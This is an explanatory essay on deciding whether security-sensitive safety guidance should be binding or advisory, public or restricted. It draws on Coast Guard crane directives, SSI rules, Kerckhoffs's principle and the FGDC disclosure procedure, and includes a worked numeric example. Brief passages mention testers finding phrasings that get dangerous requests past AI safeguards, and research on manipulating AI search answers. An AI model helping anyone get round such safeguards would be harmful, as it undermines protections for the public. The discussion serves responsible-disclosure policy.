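# Publishing or restricting security-sensitive safety guidance: binding unpublished rules, public advice, and AI safety documents

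## What security-sensitive safety guidance is and what its author must decide

Security-sensitive safety guidance tells people how to prevent harm but contains details that someone could misuse. In February 2024, for example, the United States Coast Guard, which oversees port security, ordered the owners and operators of Chinese-made ship-to-shore cranes, used to load and unload container ships, to manage the risk that outsiders might reach the cranes' controls remotely. It published a short notice in the government's daily journal, *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-4* (2024), saying that the order existed and whom it concerned, but gave the order itself only to people who could prove they had a right to see it.

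The author of such a text can rarely leave out the dangerous parts. Instructions for closing off a remote connection to a crane, for example, have to describe the connection, and that description would also be useful to a saboteur. A misuse-relevant detail is a passage that would raise a misuser's chance of success, such as one describing a known weakness or the level at which a detector sounds the alarm.

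So the author has to decide both whether readers must obey the text and who may read it. These decisions are separate, but people tend to merge them because they wrongly assume that laws are always public and that a secret government document must be an order. On February 22, 2024, one day after it issued the crane order, the Coast Guard published a proposed cybersecurity rule for ports and ships in full and invited comments. The final version, *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), is as binding as the crane order, but anyone can look up its requirements, even details such as the automatic lockout of an account after repeated failed logins.

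### Legal force and readership

A text is binding when the law requires someone to follow it and sets a consequence for not doing so. The crane order meets that test. The regulation behind it, the Coast Guard's *Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directives* (2024), lets the agency impose "mandatory measures" in response to a threat. Owners must comply by the date set or get approval for an equivalent measure, and they risk civil or criminal penalties if they do neither.

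An advisory text recommends a course of action but leaves its readers free to choose another. Advice often rests on a duty that comes from somewhere else, so readers can easily confuse the two. In its *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular (NVIC) 01-20* (2020), the Coast Guard advised port facilities on assessing weaknesses in their computer systems and stressed that the circular imposed no new requirements. A facility could disregard every recommendation in it but still had to do the assessment, because older regulations required one. Some readers of the draft mistook the examples in one enclosure for recommended parts of their own assessments, so the Coast Guard dropped the enclosure.

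Wording is not a reliable guide either. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026), a public advisory that expires on October 21, 2026, lists things that owners of Chinese-made cranes "must" do, such as separating the crane network from other port systems and monitoring all traffic on it. The first item, compliance with the Coast Guard's crane directives, is the only one with a stated legal source. The others are advice unless the unpublished directives also require them, which an outsider cannot check.

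Anyone may read a published text, but a restricted text goes only to readers whom its author or the law has approved. Restriction covers more than military or diplomatic classification, since American transport agencies also withhold a large body of unclassified material as sensitive security information (SSI). *Sensitive Security Information*, a page from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for airport security, defines SSI as information that "if publicly released, would be detrimental to transportation security". People who receive SSI for their work become "covered persons" who must protect it. Every maritime security directive of the kind issued for cranes must carry the SSI marking.

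Advice can carry the same restriction. Under TSA's *Security Directives and Information Circulars*, the agency uses information circulars to notify airports of security concerns and security directives to impose measures on them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists both as SSI, and TSA's parallel rule for aircraft operators restricts both to people with an operational need to know. However, *TSA Issues New Advisory Cybersecurity Information Circulars due to Escalating Risks*, a bulletin from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), reports that TSA asked the association to share two advisory circulars widely, and that the association posted links to them because they contained nothing security-sensitive. In that case, who could read the circulars depended on their contents rather than the type of document.

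The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, provides its *Aviation Security Manual* only to authorized entities and individuals. The manual advises governments worldwide on applying the security annex of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation.

| Combination | Example | Who may read it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
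| Binding and published (published regulation) | The Coast Guard's 2025 cybersecurity rule for ports and ships | Anyone | Maritime security law |
| Binding and restricted (restricted directive) | The Coast Guard's crane directive 105-4 | Covered persons with a need to know | Maritime security law |
| Advisory and published (public advisory) | The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2026 advisory on foreign port equipment | Anyone | Nothing of its own; existing duties still apply |
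| Advisory and restricted (restricted advice) | ICAO's security manual for governments | Authorized entities and individuals | Nothing of its own; the treaty standards still apply |

### Who writes these texts

Congress gave the Coast Guard and TSA the power to make rules, so their orders are binding even on recipients who disagree with them. Regulators also write advice about their own rules. To help ports meet the 2025 rule, the Coast Guard published a circular with a sample letter for appointing a cybersecurity officer and an optional method for identifying critical computer systems, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Releases New Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance Guidance*.

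International bodies depend largely on governments to put their texts into effect. ICAO addresses its standards to states, which apply them to airports through national law. Where no such law exists, compliance can be uneven. *Understanding the Coast Guard's Cybersecurity Rule* (Baker and Echols, 2025) reports that the industry unevenly applied the voluntary cyber guidelines of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. It describes the Coast Guard's 2025 rule as the first enforceable federal framework to require cybersecurity measures of American ships and port facilities.

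A company's managers can discipline an employee who ignores its policy, and its board can rewrite the policy if compliance turns out to be expensive. A port operator cannot amend the Coast Guard's rule for that reason. A customer or neighbor usually cannot enforce a company's policy unless the company has put it into a contract or a statute obliges the company to follow what it has published.

Publication therefore serves a different purpose for a company policy than for a law, which people need to read in order to obey. People outside a company need the text of its policy to notice when the company departs from it or rewrites it, and often their scrutiny is the main reason the company keeps its commitments.

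### Safety frameworks and system cards

Developers of advanced AI models write documents that raise the same questions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A system card, published when a model is released, describes the model's capabilities and risks, how the developer tested for them, and the safeguards in place. Readers can compare what a developer promised in its framework with what it reports in its system cards.

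Frameworks became a subject of government policy in 2023. Before an international summit on AI safety that November, Britain urged the developers of the most capable models to publish their safety policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was a companion for readers of those policies. In its main procedure, a developer names an outcome that it wants to avoid, such as releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. It chooses in advance which test results would count as reaching that point and which safeguards it would then need before going further. It also prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are not ready. The UK government wanted thresholds concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one, and it suggested that developers might publish them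 for outside scrutiny. The document offered a set of options, and the policies it described were voluntary.

A safety framework thus falls in the published half of the table, but its legal force depends on whether a statute or contract backs it. Deciding what to put in it, or in a system card, is harder. Suppose testers find a phrasing that gets a dangerous request past a model's safeguards. An outside researcher needs that phrasing to confirm the failure and check the repair, but so does anyone who wants the dangerous answer. The British document addressed this by proposing that developers share different information with governments, other developers, independent third parties and the public. Governments face the same choice when they write their own documents, and the United States has not published its framework for reviewing AI models.

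### What publication does for defenders and misusers

Publication informs defenders, critics and the people at risk. It also informs misusers, because nobody can choose the readers of a public document.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2003), in *Internet Shield*, argued for openness using the example of door locks. Many office buildings use master-key systems, in which each tenant's key opens one door and the janitor's key opens all of them. In 2003 a researcher at AT&T published a weakness in these systems: a person with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make a master key. Locksmiths had known this for more than a century and had not told the public. Safer designs existed, but few customers asked for them because few understood what they were buying. The locksmiths' secrecy had not kept the method from criminals either. In 1994 a thief stole jewels worth $1.5 million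 from hotel safe-deposit boxes, using a master key he had made himself.

The same column contains the best example for secrecy. A British researcher had published code that exploited a flaw in a Microsoft database program. About six months later, the SQL Slammer worm used that flaw and disrupted Seattle's emergency-call network and much of Bank of America's network of 13,000 cash machines. Microsoft had released a patch when the flaw became public, but it protected only people who installed it. Schneier reported that defenders of secrecy argue the worm's author might never have written it without the published information. He rejected that argument, saying that before researchers routinely published such flaws, software companies routinely denied them and did not bother to fix them.

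Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, went further and called it "extremely dangerous" to discourage or outlaw discussion of weaknesses. Their example is a weakness in the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. They argued that silence about such a weakness can let attackers learn of it long before most defenders do, and that in this case it probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection.

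*Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, takes nearly the opposite view of the facts. On its account, in many cases, perhaps most, a software flaw poses little danger to the public until somebody publishes it with a working method of attack. Schneier thought that most flaws were already common knowledge among hackers by the time the press reported them. The main question is therefore how much misusers know before publication, and neither side offers a count. The jewel thief who knew a trick and the damage Slammer did with a published flaw are single cases. Flaws that stayed hidden and hurt nobody go unreported, so the memorable cases are a poor sample.

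Publication's benefit to critics is easier to document. After publishing its cybersecurity proposal in 2024, the Coast Guard took comments and then changed the text. It required two drills a year instead of at least one every three months, and it gave owners 24 months instead of 12 for their first cybersecurity assessment. The regulation governing restricted directives such as the crane order calls only for consultation with interested federal agencies.

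### Kerckhoffs's principle and the unrepaired fault

Cryptographers have a well-known rule, Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even when its enemies know its design. It comes from a study of military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published in 1883. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* defines it more precisely: a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should be considered public knowledge.

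A sound door lock follows the rule. A burglar who studies the manufacturer's published drawings still does not know the cuts on a particular customer's key. If the customer loses the key, a locksmith can reset the lock so that the old key no longer works. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can easily use different keys in different places, so one loss does limited damage. They can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess, which they cannot do for a design. A key of 128 random binary digits has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker trying a trillion every second would need, on average, more than five billion billion years to find it.

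The principle that a system must remain secure if exposed does not itself require publication, a distinction Schneier (2002) drew in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*. He argued that publishing is useful in cryptography because many capable people are willing to check ciphers, and because many others on the same side need to build them and can learn from the results. Without those people, a designer gains little by publishing even a design that could safely be public.

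The principle also fits some systems better than others. A cipher's designer can limit what must stay secret to one key. Schneier gives the example of airline security, which has dozens of secrets, including the construction of the cockpit door and the exact settings of the bomb-detection equipment, and no one can reduce them to one. Princeton CITP gives the example of a wartime troopship, whose safety depends on keeping its route secret. Much security-sensitive guidance concerns secrets like these.

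Kerckhoffs's principle fits an unrepaired fault worst of all. The security of the master-key locks depended on keeping the method of attack secret. Every building with the system shared that secret, and locksmiths could not change it as they would change a key. Schneier's rule is that anything which must stay hidden for a system to be secure is part of its key. By that rule, locksmiths had relied on the same key for a century of customers and had never replaced it. Kerckhoffs's principle correctly implies that such a lock is badly designed, but it doesn't help the author of a safety notice decide what to publish before the locks are replaced. It would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for printing the method, because it describes systems that stay secure after exposure, and these locks do not.

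Keeping a flaw secret indefinitely is no better supported. CERIAS argues that secrecy helps for a while because it makes an attacker work harder, and the attacker's probing may give warning. It calls security that rests mainly on hiding a flaw "brittle" because the protection ends when the secret gets out, and it expects determined opponents to find the flaw eventually. It recommends building systems with several layers of protection so that owners can tolerate a disclosed flaw until they fix it, but concedes that few consumer systems are built that way.

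## Judging whether a detail helps misusers more than defenders

Most sensitive documents contain only a few passages that would help a misuser, so the author should judge them passage by passage. For example, a government database of plants that store dangerous chemicals might list each plant's location, the amount of poison on site that day and the home addresses of the security managers. Neighbors need to know that the plant exists and have a good claim to know roughly how much poison it holds. The managers' addresses are useful to an attacker but not to the neighbors. If an official treated the database as a single item, they would have to either publish the addresses or hide the plants from the people living nearby.

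Five questions decide how to treat each passage:

- How useful is it to a misuser?
- Can the misuser already get it somewhere else?
- Who needs it for protection?
- Can anyone repair the weakness it describes, and how quickly would the repair reach everyone?
- What errors could outsiders correct if they saw it?

The passage's uplift is how much it raises a misuser's chance of success beyond what already available material allows. It depends on how useful the passage is to the misuser and how available its content already is. The benefits to weigh against uplift are protection, repair and correction.

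American officials had to make such judgments quickly after September 11, 2001, when some agencies withdrew maps and other data from the public. Much of the method for making them dates from the next four years.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer-security experts say "there is no security through obscurity," while an American slogan of the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships." Swire's 2004 article, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles them by separating two effects of disclosure. It can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and it can help defenders by showing them how to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it. Either effect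 can be large or small, which gives four cases. The examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from Swire.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the site of a well-known bridge | Open source: the design of a widely used cipher |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence: the route of a troopship | Information sharing: the method of an attack that is spreading among similar companies |

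The information-sharing case is the hard one, and it covers much security-sensitive guidance, such as instructions for closing off a crane's remote connection. An author will usually want such guidance to reach defenders without reaching everyone.

Swire also explained why computer experts and soldiers came to opposite views of secrecy. Secrecy protects best against a first attack, when the attacker does not yet know what the defender has hidden, and protects badly when attackers can try repeatedly and easily, as they can with firewalls, encryption and mass-market software. *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), a reply to critics on a security mailing list, names the features that matter: how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, and whether they tell each other. Swire added that some physical sites share these features. A checkpoint that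 thousands of people pass through every day is probably closer to a firewall than to a military base, so an author should not count on its routine staying secret.

Open-source advocates base their case for openness on the assumptions that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defenses, and spreads good defenses to other people. Swire thought secrecy was more useful than they allowed because one or more of these assumptions often fails. He concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them act. Owners of home internet routers fit that description, but publication adds less to the protection of port operators because the Coast Guard knows who they are and can give them orders.

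Barry Fitzgerald, a reader of the mailing list, argued that the model exaggerated the disagreement, since free-software advocates demand disclosure only of programs that people have received, not of private systems. His point suggests that defenders have the strongest claim to details about equipment they own. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, liked the article but noted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that it ranked the factors only as high or low. He also thought it was harder than Swire admitted to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and warned that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions, such as assuming that a secret will take weeks to work out. His criticism applies to every method in this section.

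### What RAND found in public maps

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the U.S. Geological Survey, which both produce maps for the federal government, asked the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, whether terrorists could exploit the geospatial data that federal agencies published. This data includes maps, aerial images and other records tied to places. For *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, RAND's Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) surveyed 465 federal programs and offices, searching more than 5,000 federal websites, and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites.

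Fewer than 6% of those datasets, at most 37, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, at most six, looked both useful and impossible to get elsewhere. None was so critical that an attack would fail without it. The team also examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and foreign suppliers, and found that many offered identical, similar or better data.

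Attackers need little information to choose a target, and much of it is public or visible from the street. To plan an attack, they need current knowledge of the site's interior, weak points and security routine, which published maps rarely contain. The researchers thought attackers would more likely get that knowledge by watching the site, reading trade journals or talking to people familiar with such facilities.

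These figures are good evidence that an alarming label such as "critical infrastructure" is a poor guide to sensitivity. They are weaker evidence about risk, because RAND's researchers judged usefulness themselves and a count of datasets does not show how much damage the few sensitive ones could do. The team said its findings did not rule out exploitation of public data. It recommended that officials screen each dataset by asking whether it is useful to an attacker, whether it is unique, and whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs the losses to everyone else who uses it.

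### The 2005 decision procedure

The Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC), which coordinates mapping data across the U.S. government, drew on RAND's analysis to write a procedure for officials. Its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) is a decision tree with 14 steps. If an agency did not create the data, it follows the instructions that came with them. Otherwise, it applies RAND's three filters in order, recording its reasoning as it goes. If the data fail any of them, the agency has no justification for a safeguard.

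For the usefulness test, the official considers what information an attacker would want. Floor plans, shift changes and known weak points count as sensitive, but a facility's existence and general layout do not. A daily inventory of hazardous material is more worrying than a yearly average. For the uniqueness test, the official checks whether an attacker could see the information in person or find it in old maps, telephone directories or libraries. An agency might want to remove police stations from an online map, for example, but the public has to know where they are and anyone can drive past one.

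The balancing test is the hardest to apply. The FGDC gives the example of one plant that stores 50,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical and another that stores 20. An attacker could use the figures to choose between the plants, but a family could also use them to learn which plant to worry about. The committee left open whether the public needs the quantity or only the fact that the chemical is there. It warned officials who consult police and security agencies that these agencies tend to overestimate the risk from map data and often do not know how much is available elsewhere, while the benefits are scattered among users whom the officials' own agency may never have met.

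An agency that decides to protect the data must first consider changing them, for example by replacing exact quantities with summaries, deleting staff addresses or making locations less precise. It then puts the altered version through the same tests. It may restrict access only if no change would both reduce the risk and leave something useful to the public. The FGDC noted that alteration can itself reveal information, since a blurred patch on an aerial photograph shows where the sensitive building is.

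The procedure is easy to audit, and it requires anyone who wants secrecy to justify it. Its main flaw is that it treats availability as a yes-or-no question, so the analysis stops once an official finds the information in an open source.

### When the detail is available elsewhere

The reasoning behind that rule is that withholding a detail attackers can already get protects nobody and harms other users. This is often true, but a detail might be called "available" because it sits in an obscure manual, a criminal market sells it, a skilled person could work it out, or someone else will soon publish it. How much publishing the detail would help attackers differs in each case.

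*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general notion that a capable person could develop without further help, and sometimes proof that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public, so repeating a known fact can still do harm. An attacker has many methods to choose from, and a defender's ranked list of the worst weaknesses saves the attacker a great deal of searching, even if every item on it is already public.

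Bostrom also notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because it draws attention to an idea and an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom did not try to weigh the hazards he catalogued against the benefits of information, so his catalogue helps an author notice risks but does not settle what to publish. He thought that in many cases the best response to these hazards was to do nothing.

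AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that publishing a detail mainly affects misusers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are able to use the detail but could not have found it on their own. A detail that foreign intelligence services already know can therefore still help misusers, because many more of them lack an intelligence service's staff. The form of publication also affects who benefits, since a scientific insight mostly helps experts, while finished code mostly helps people who could not have written it.

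Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, all of them publish, and each can truthfully say that it made no difference. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should adopt. This is good advice for a regulator or a professional body, which can influence other publishers. But if a lone author knows that a rival's paper will appear next week, refusing to publish delays the information by only a week, which can still be worthwhile if a fix is due by then.

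*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) uses the argument from availability carefully. The paper measures how people can influence the answers of AI search tools by posting material online, including how much the choice of platform and the number of posts matter. It acknowledges that manipulators could use these findings, but publishes them because companies already sell such manipulation and defenders need the figures to decide what to fix first. It withholds the templates used to generate the posts. This is consistent with the argument from availability, because a free, finished tool would reach people who would never have bought one. Researchers have an interest in publishing their own work, so an outside reviewer's view of how much the market already offers would carry more weight.

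### Whether defenders can act on the detail

A detail that helps misusers may still be worth publishing if it helps defenders more. Whether it does depends largely on whether a fix exists and can spread. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the fix automatically. The master-key weakness published in 2003 could not be fixed this way. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, owners would have had to replace the locks by hand in each building and give up the convenience of a master key.

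Some knowledge is useless for protection. A centrifuge blueprint would help a country enrich uranium but would not help its neighbor build a better bomb shelter. Research on making viruses does less for defense when the virus is hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which has no vaccine. They consider many misuses of AI similarly hard to defend against because these misuses exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

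Computer-security researchers tend to disagree. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes their community as overwhelmingly in favor of developing and studying tools that people can also misuse, because the same tools protect dissidents and journalists and because nobody can reduce harms without studying them. The two sides are partly considering different cases. A flaw in an AI model that a company runs on its own computers resembles a flaw in a website, which the company can fix for all its users at once. Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The researchers' argument therefore applies to the hosted model but not to the downloaded one.

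How much outsiders can correct also depends on the subject. The Coast Guard changed its cybersecurity rule after reading public comments, but soldiers learn almost nothing by publishing the location of their land mines, an example that Shevlane and Dafoe take from Swire. Outsiders can correct a method, a threshold or an assumption about how a port works because they know things the author doesn't, but they can rarely correct a list of passwords. When only a few specialists could spot a mistake, the author can get much of the benefit of publishing a passage by sending it to them privately.

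### Newer work on AI and biological information

Papers from 2025 and 2026 treat the level of detail as the main factor. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what government AI safety institutes should tell one another. It places model test results in a "gray area", where sharing detailed results would build more trust but could damage the institutes' relations with developers. Early safety research could also reveal how to make models more capable.

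*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on forecasting harm from AI favored sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to other people than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. If they are right, an author can sometimes remove the most dangerous part of a safety document without making it much less useful to readers.

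*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests strong security or non-disclosure agreements when outside testers of AI models handle information that could do harm if they misused or leaked it. Its examples are information on particular pathogens, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and "scaffolding", the tools and instructions that testers build around a model to draw out its abilities. Developers must likewise decide how much biological and cyber detail to publish in their system cards. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that a team that believes it has built a conscious system share what it has learned but generally not the full technical details, since other people might copy the system and mistreat it.

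The agreement among these papers is weaker support for their recommendations than it appears. The people who wrote them work on related problems and read one another's work, and the recommendations rest on argument and expert opinion. None of the papers measures how much a given level of detail helps a misuser.

### A worked example with invented numbers

This invented example uses made-up numbers to show how the five questions interact. A regulator has learned how an outsider could disable a safety valve on a common type of pump and how operators can prevent it. The author must decide what to do with the passage that explains this. Each option's score is the harm it avoids compared with leaving the passage out, which scores zero. One unit is the harm from an ordinary accident.

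Publishing the passage would reach 800 operators who would not otherwise learn of the problem. Each has a 0.1% risk of an accident, which the passage would halve, so publication would avoid 0.4 units of harm. Outsiders' corrections would add 0.2 to that benefit. Publication would also raise two capable misusers' chances of success by 5 percentage points each, and each success would do 10 units of harm, for an expected loss of 1.0. The alternative is to deliver the passage privately to 600 operators, with a 10% risk that it leaks to the misusers.

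| | Publish | Deliver privately |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents avoided | 800 × 0.1% × ½ = 0.4 | 600 × 0.1% × ½ = 0.3 |
| Outsiders' corrections | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected misuse, uplift of 5 points | 2 × 5% × 10 = 1.0 | 10% × 1.0 = 0.1 |
| Net result, uplift of 5 points | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Expected misuse, uplift of 1 point | 2 × 1% × 10 = 0.2 | 10% × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Net result, uplift of 1 point | +0.4 | +0.28 |

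With an uplift of 5 points, publishing does more harm than good and private delivery is the best choice. Now suppose that most of the passage is already in trade manuals, so that the uplift is only 1 point. Publishing then wins, because it reaches more operators and attracts corrections. (If operators have read those manuals too, their gain shrinks as well. Halving it leaves publishing ahead, at +0.2 against +0.13.)

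Publishing does more good than harm whenever the uplift is below 3 points, but it beats private delivery only below about 1.7. At 2 points, publishing scores +0.2 and private delivery +0.26. An official following the FGDC's tree would publish in that case, because the tree compares the harm from publication only with its benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to compare all the available forms of disclosure avoids this mistake. The margin is small, though, and the table leaves out the cost of vetting operators and the public's interest in knowing what its regulator has found, either of which could reverse the result.

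An attack can be so harmful that neither publishing nor private delivery is justified. If a successful attack did 100 units of harm instead of 10, then at 5 points of uplift publishing would score −9.4 and private delivery −0.7. The author should then leave the passage out, or give it to so few operators that a leak becomes very unlikely.

### Objections to the test

**The inputs are guesses.** Nobody knows how many capable misusers exist or how much a paragraph would help them, and precise-looking results can hide that uncertainty. The author can still use ranges. In the invented example, private delivery beats publication at every uplift from 2 to 8 points, so an author who knows only that the true figure is in that range can choose private delivery. If the range runs from half a point to 8, the answer depends on where the true figure falls, and the next thing to investigate is how much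 of the detail is already in circulation.

Written guesses are also easier to challenge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for AI safety research that would require a committee to complete a form before restricting any result. The form covers who could misuse the result, how and at what scale, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. It also records the chosen level of disclosure and a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A reviewer could see which guesses the decision rests on, though the form would not make those guesses accurate.

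**Misusers can combine details from several documents.** One document may name the model of a pump, another its maintenance schedule and a third the layout of the building. Each could pass the test alone. The FGDC recognized this problem with merged datasets and told agencies to evaluate the merged set separately and to consult whoever supplied any sensitive part.

Suppose the author in the invented example has two such passages. Each alone gives 1 point of uplift, so testing them separately favors publishing both. If together they give 5 points, publishing both scores only +0.2 and delivering both privately scores +0.5. Publishing one and delivering the other privately scores highest, at +0.62, which is the argument for splitting a document. The test therefore has to be repeated on the assembled text, together with whatever the same publisher has already released. The objection that a passage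 is dangerous in combination is easy to abuse, because almost any fact could be part of some dangerous combination. An official who relies on it should be able to name the other fragments and say what they would reveal together.

**A capable AI model may reconstruct what the author withheld.** AI help lowers the uplift from publishing a detail, because more people can work it out for themselves, but it also increases the number of misusers who can use the detail once it is published. If AI cut the uplift in the example from 5 points to 1 and raised the number of capable misusers from two to ten, the expected loss from publication would still be exactly 1.0. AI's abilities alone therefore don't show that withholding has become pointless.

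However, Bostrom's idea hazard becomes more important, since a hint that once helped only experts may now be enough for a novice with a good model. The FGDC requires an agency to test its altered data again, and an author can do something similar before release by giving a capable model the redacted text and asking it to fill the gap. If the model succeeds, the redaction is not protecting much, and the author has to cut more or accept that the text will help misusers.

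Such a check will probably catch general methods more often than local facts. A model might work out how to disable a type of valve from engineering principles and public manuals, but it cannot deduce how much poison a particular plant holds today or when the plant's guards change shift unless someone has recorded those facts where the model can find them. The FGDC was most concerned about such specific, timely information, and withholding it still works.

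## Choosing between a binding instruction and advice: the maritime case

An author who knows which passages to withhold still has to decide whether to require readers to follow the text or only advise them. The Coast Guard did both within five years to address the exposure of port computers to attack. It published advice in March 2020 (Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular 01-20), gave restricted orders to crane owners in February and November 2024 (Maritime Security Directives 105-4 and 105-5), and published a binding rule for ships and ports in January 2025. Its notices don't include the number of owners who followed each text, so an outsider can compare the powers and procedure behind the texts but not their results.

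| | Circular 01-20 | Directives 105-4 and 105-5 | 2025 cybersecurity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can demand | Nothing new | Specific measures against a particular threat | Minimum measures for all American ships and port facilities that need a security plan |
| Time to issue | 32 months from public draft to final text | In force as soon as the Coast Guard sets; drafting time unknown | Just under 11 months from proposal to final text; last deadline in July 2027 |
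| Who could comment | Anyone | Federal agencies | Anyone |
| Cost of ignoring it | None, if the facility meets its older duties another way | Fines, prosecution, suspended operations | Fines, suspended operations |

### What the circular could do

Circular 01-20 explained a duty that dated from 2003, when the Coast Guard first required port facilities to look for weaknesses in their communications equipment, "including computer systems and networks". Many technical standards could have helped the facilities do this, but the agency's experience suggested that many owners did not know about them or use them. The Coast Guard published a draft circular in July 2017, gave the public 90 days to respond and received 25 letters.

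Three commenters asked the Coast Guard to name the security technology a facility should have, while others warned that no mandated tool would suit every site. The Coast Guard left the choice to each facility, including how often to install security patches, though it warned that waiting for a scheduled date gives attackers an opportunity. The draft had also recommended that facilities add computer security measures whenever the Coast Guard raised the general alert level for ports. After commenters called this impractical, the agency deleted the passage because some alerts have nothing to do with computers.

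Many readers still mistook the advice for a binding rule. The draft circular printed the Coast Guard's recommendations in italics under each regulation, and commenters asked how the agency meant to enforce them. The agency answered that the circular "is not subject to enforcement as a regulation", but that inspectors would check whether each facility had assessed its computer systems. Some commenters also argued that the underlying law covered only physical security. Advice could not settle that dispute, which Congress resolved in 2018 by amending the law to name cybersecurity explicitly.

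The circular took about three times as long to finish as the 2025 rule took to go from proposal to final text, and most of the circular's time came after the comments closed. The true gap is smaller, because work on the rule began before the Coast Guard proposed it. Even so, advice saves time only if the agency issues it without a long consultation.

### How a directive works, step by step

The procedure for a directive is in section 101.405 of the maritime security regulations. Under the U.S. Coast Guard text in force in 2024, it runs as follows:

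1. The Coast Guard decides that ships or ports need extra security measures, because of either a specific threat or a broader threat assessment. Only the Commandant, who heads the service, or the Commandant's delegate may issue the directive.
2. It consults the federal agencies with an interest in the subject.
3. It marks the directive as SSI, whatever the text contains.
4. It "immediately" publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
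5. An owner asks the local Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for port security in that area, or the District Commander above that officer, for a copy. The owner has to prove that it is a covered person with a need to know.
6. An owner with a required security plan acknowledges receipt by the date in the directive.
7. The same owner reports how it has carried out the measures, or how it will.
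8. An owner that cannot carry out a measure proposes an equivalent one, with reasons, and then does whatever the Coast Guard approves.

The acknowledgement and the report give the Coast Guard a record of who holds the text and what each owner has done about it, which the circular never did. The provision for equivalent measures helps only owners who are unable to comply, not those who think the measure is pointless. Under the 2025 rule, by contrast, an owner that has completed the required cybersecurity assessment may ask the Coast Guard to waive a requirement that the assessment has shown to be unnecessary.

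The Coast Guard has sometimes been slow to announce its security directives publicly. It announced the first crane directive two days after issuing it and the second six days after it became available, but it took 28 days to announce a 2025 revision of its piracy directive. The longest delay was for an earlier revision of the piracy directive, which the agency completed on May 11, 2009. The public notice, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Maritime Security Directive 104-6 (Rev 2 and 3)* (2010), appeared more than a year later and also covered the next revision. Owners who read the trade press had heard within two days, but an owner who relied only on the notice would have learned of a binding order long after it took effect. An agency that issues restricted orders should therefore contact each known recipient directly and use the public notice as a backup.

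### Penalties and appeals

Two federal maritime statutes set the penalties for disobeying a directive, and the regulation adds a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. Federal agencies adjust such ceilings for inflation, so the current maximum may be higher. The Coast Guard may also detain a ship, refuse it entry to port or suspend a terminal's operations, and a terminal may not operate if the Coast Guard revokes its security plan. A few days' closure would probably cost a busy container terminal far more than the fine.

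The 2025 rule is part of the same regulations, so the Coast Guard can enforce it with the same $25,000 penalty and powers over ships and terminals. An agency therefore does not need to keep an order secret to make it enforceable.

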